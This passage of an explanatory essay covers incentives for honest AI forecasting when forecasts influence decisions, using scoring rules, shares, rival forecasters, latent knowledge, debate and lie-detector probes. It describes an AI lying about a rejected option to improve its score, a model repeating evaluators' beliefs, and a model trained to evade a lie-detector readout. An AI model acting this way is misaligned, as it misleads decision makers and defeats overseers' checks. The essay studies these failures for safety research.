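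The problem largely disappears if one of two rival forecasters knows the true probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a simple comparison can then identify the expert within a fixed number of forecasts. For each question, divide the probability that the ignorant forecaster gave to what happened by the probability that the expert gave to it. Suppose the true chance is 0.6, the expert says 0.6 and the ignorant forecaster says 0.3. The ratio is 0.5 if the event happens and 1.75 if it doesn't, so its average is

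0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1.

The average ratio cannot exceed 1, whatever the ignorant forecaster predicts. Multiplying the ratios over many questions therefore gives the forecaster no expected lead, and the chance that it is ever ahead by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20.

Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each number its rival gives. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains every other day. But if a rival says 100% before each wet day, checking those days separately shows that the 50% forecasts were miscalibrated, since it rained on all of them.

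Both methods work only if somebody knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if nobody does, every forecaster can pass such a comparison with false forecasts, however events turn out. There may well be nobody who knows the truth about who will control the stars.

Lance Fortnow and Vohra exploited a different weakness of the ignorant forecaster's strategy, the enormous amount of computation it can require. In their test, the sequence of events spells out a number followed by its factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. A forecaster who knows how Nature produces the sequence knows which factors are coming, but an ignorant one has to find them, which for very large numbers is much harder than multiplying the factors to check the answer. Foster and Vohra thought a fast method of factoring unlikely. They suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than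 itself. Any large language model is vastly more complicated than a Brier score, so their advice is a reason to prefer tests that are hard to pass by computation alone.

### When the forecast decides what happens

The ignorant forecaster had no influence on the weather, but the thousand-year forecast can affect the outcome because the body will use it to choose a rule. Suppose the AI knows the true chances that nobody dominates, which are 0.6 under equal shares and 0.1 under first claim. The body adopts whichever rule the AI rates higher, and someone eventually scores the forecast for that rule.

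| Forecast for equal shares | Forecast for first claim | Rule adopted | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.1 | Equal shares | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 0.05 (a lie) | 0.1 | First claim | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

The Brier score is proper, but it rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect which question gets an answer. Here the forecast can affect which rule the body adopts, so the score favours whichever rule has the more predictable outcome. Lower scores are better, so the AI gains by lying about the other rule, and the lie is never scored because the body rejects that rule. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives the extreme case, in which an option that is certain to end badly offers the expert a perfect score.

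An AI would tell this lie only if it were choosing its forecasts to get a good score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) describes several ways this could happen. For example, a model might search for the forecasts with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best once deployed. Training on questions about the past wouldn't reward the lie directly, since those forecasts can't change what happened. But a model that had learned to aim for good scores might still do so when its forecasts could influence events.

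People already respond to scores in unintended ways. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on one platform about a question on antitrust lawsuits. A "yes" would earn points soon, but a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, and by then the forecaster expected not to care. This favors forecasts that lean toward "yes". The thousand-year forecast has the opposite bias, toward "no", because the question can resolve in the next century only if somebody comes to dominate. An AI that cared only about its score in that period should therefore forecast 0.

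### Random choice, shares and rival forecasters

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that a general guarantee of honest forecasts for every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The body making the decision must also divide each score by the probability it gave to the option it chose. The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks, and questions that are less likely to be marked have to count for more.

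Suppose the body takes the AI's preferred rule 90% of the time and the other rule 10% of the time:

| Method | Expected score if honest | Expected score if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the preferred rule | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Take it 90% of the time, without dividing | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Take it 90% of the time and divide | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Randomising alone still lets the AI gain by lying. With the division, the expected total is the same as if someone scored both forecasts every time, so lying leaves the AI 0.30 worse off.

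For a decision made once, the body has to actually choose at random and follow the result. Giving the first-claim rule a 10% chance lowers the probability that nobody dominates from 0.6 to 0.55. One time in ten, the body would have to impose a rule that the AI predicts will fail, perhaps irreversibly. Cutting the chance to 1 in 1,000 would lower the probability by only 0.0005. But the AI's incentive to be honest about the rejected rule would then depend on a very rare draw that is weighted a thousandfold, and Hudson points out that training a model on such small probabilities takes enormous amounts of data. Hudson also doubts that people can commit to taking options that are bad enough. If the AI predicts that the body will draw again after an unwelcome result, the incentive disappears.

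Randomising makes more sense for small decisions that people make repeatedly. Suppose an agency grants 200 asteroid leases and randomly gives 20 of them the less promising set of terms. It could then score the AI's forecasts for both sets of terms within a few years. This would usefully test whether the AI makes honest conditional forecasts, but it would provide little evidence of how the AI behaves when the stakes are much higher.

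Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid randomising by giving the expert shares in the result. Suppose a share pays 1 if nobody dominates, and the body sells it in small pieces at prices that rise evenly from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends the equal-shares rule, it should buy every piece priced below 0.6, for an expected profit of 0.18. If it recommends the first-claim rule, it should buy only up to 0.1, for an expected profit of 0.005. So it does best by recommending the better rule, and its purchases reveal that it gives a 0.6 probability to nobody dominating under that rule.

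The body would not learn the 0.1, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scheme gives the expert no reason to recommend a worse option, it can reward accuracy only about the expected value of the recommended option. Someone also has to assign a numerical value to every possible outcome. Hudson objects that this is often very hard, and that an outcome might change what the decision maker values or can honestly report. An AI with shares in dispersed ownership would profit if the people measuring ownership were fooled.

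Hudson proposes scoring two AIs against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Neither benefits from steering the body towards an easy question, because that would help both equally. If one forecasts 0.05 for equal shares and the other honestly forecasts 0.6, the body can act on the more favourable forecast and adopt equal shares. The dishonest AI expects to lose by 0.30. The body never has to take the worse option at random, which is a clear advantage for a decision made once. But the main proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a toy environment. Two AIs with the same mistaken belief would tie. The AIs also have only a weak incentive to be honest about the rejected rule. Like the other remedies, this method needs an outcome to score.

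### Knowledge that training can't reach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more general problem in 2020. People can train a model to predict what Alice will say next, because they can compare its predictions with her words. The model may get good at this by inferring what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts. Christiano called information inaccessible if people can't check it and can't get a model to report it correctly by training on things they can check. A model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next year correctly, but Christiano doubted this kind of transfer and didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

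*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the screen may look normal during a catastrophe. The model might represent the tampering internally, but its training rewards only a correct prediction of the picture. The paper's title refers to the problem of getting a model to report the information it represents internally in such cases.

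A public register of star systems could play the same role as the cameras. One holder might control most systems through front companies while the register shows thousands of small owners. An AI trained on questions resolved from registers might forecast what the register will show, and answer "dispersed" even if it had worked out who really controlled the systems.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof compares an honest model with one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the two models behave identically there and get the same reward. They give different answers only on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. If the evaluator makes predictable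 mistakes during training, a fully capable model will learn to repeat them.

Imagine two AIs that give identical forecasts on every question resolving within ten years. When asked about equal shares in the year 3000, the first reports its real estimate of 0.1, while the second says 0.6 because the members of the body would find that most convincing. Evaluators couldn't use short-range records to distinguish the two AIs.

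The theorem shows that training may produce the second AI, but not how likely that is. Short-range forecasting is also a fairly good setting for teaching honesty, because the scores depend more on events than on human opinion. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A real AI might have no internal concept that matches what people mean by "control", in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

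### Generalisation, debate and internal states

One reply is that honesty on easy questions may generalise to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally. For example, they trained a probe to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder tasks. They also tested methods that use no correct answers.

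None of the methods was reliable. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the researchers mixed mathematics with political value statements, which have no agreed answer, and the methods assigned about the same confidence to both. A similar method might assign as much confidence to claims about institutions in the year 3000 as to arithmetic.

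In one encouraging result, the probe trained on comparing numbers could distinguish safe from malicious computer commands fairly well in a model with 70 billion parameters, scoring 0.87 where chance is 0.5. It scored only 0.67 in a model with 8 billion. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better. But Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody knows the answers, a method's failure can go unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

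A second reply is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. This should help the judge if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41% of the time before a debate and 58% after it. On related subtopics, their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges, making them less accurate in some settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about weak judges.

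Debate could help the body find a calculation error or a missing scenario in the thousand-year forecast. But researchers could measure how much debate helped in the study of discoveries only because they knew the right answers. If one AI argues that small holders will form alliances and the other argues that people will sell their shares, the judge may have no way to tell whether the more persuasive argument is true.

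The third reply is to look for signs of dishonesty inside the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's internal state as it answers a follow-up question about whether its last message was a lie. To train the probe, the researchers collected honest and dishonest answers to questions that the model could answer correctly under neutral conditions. This training requires questions with known answers, so using the probe on forecasts about the year 3000 would again depend on whether it generalises beyond such questions.

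A model can also learn to evade such a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to hide its knowledge from their readout, and recommends using the readout only alongside other checks. Researchers can also train a second model to answer plain-language questions about the first one's internal state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that the second model can fail to mention a hidden concept even when a probe can find that concept inside the second model itself. Its failure to report anything suspicious is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

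Internal evidence would be most useful against the lie about equal shares, where the AI believes the probability is 0.6 but says 0.05. If a probe detected the lie, the body would know not to trust the comparison, even though nobody could ever score the forecast for the rejected rule. A probe wouldn't help against an AI that sincerely believes 0.6 when the right probability is 0.1.
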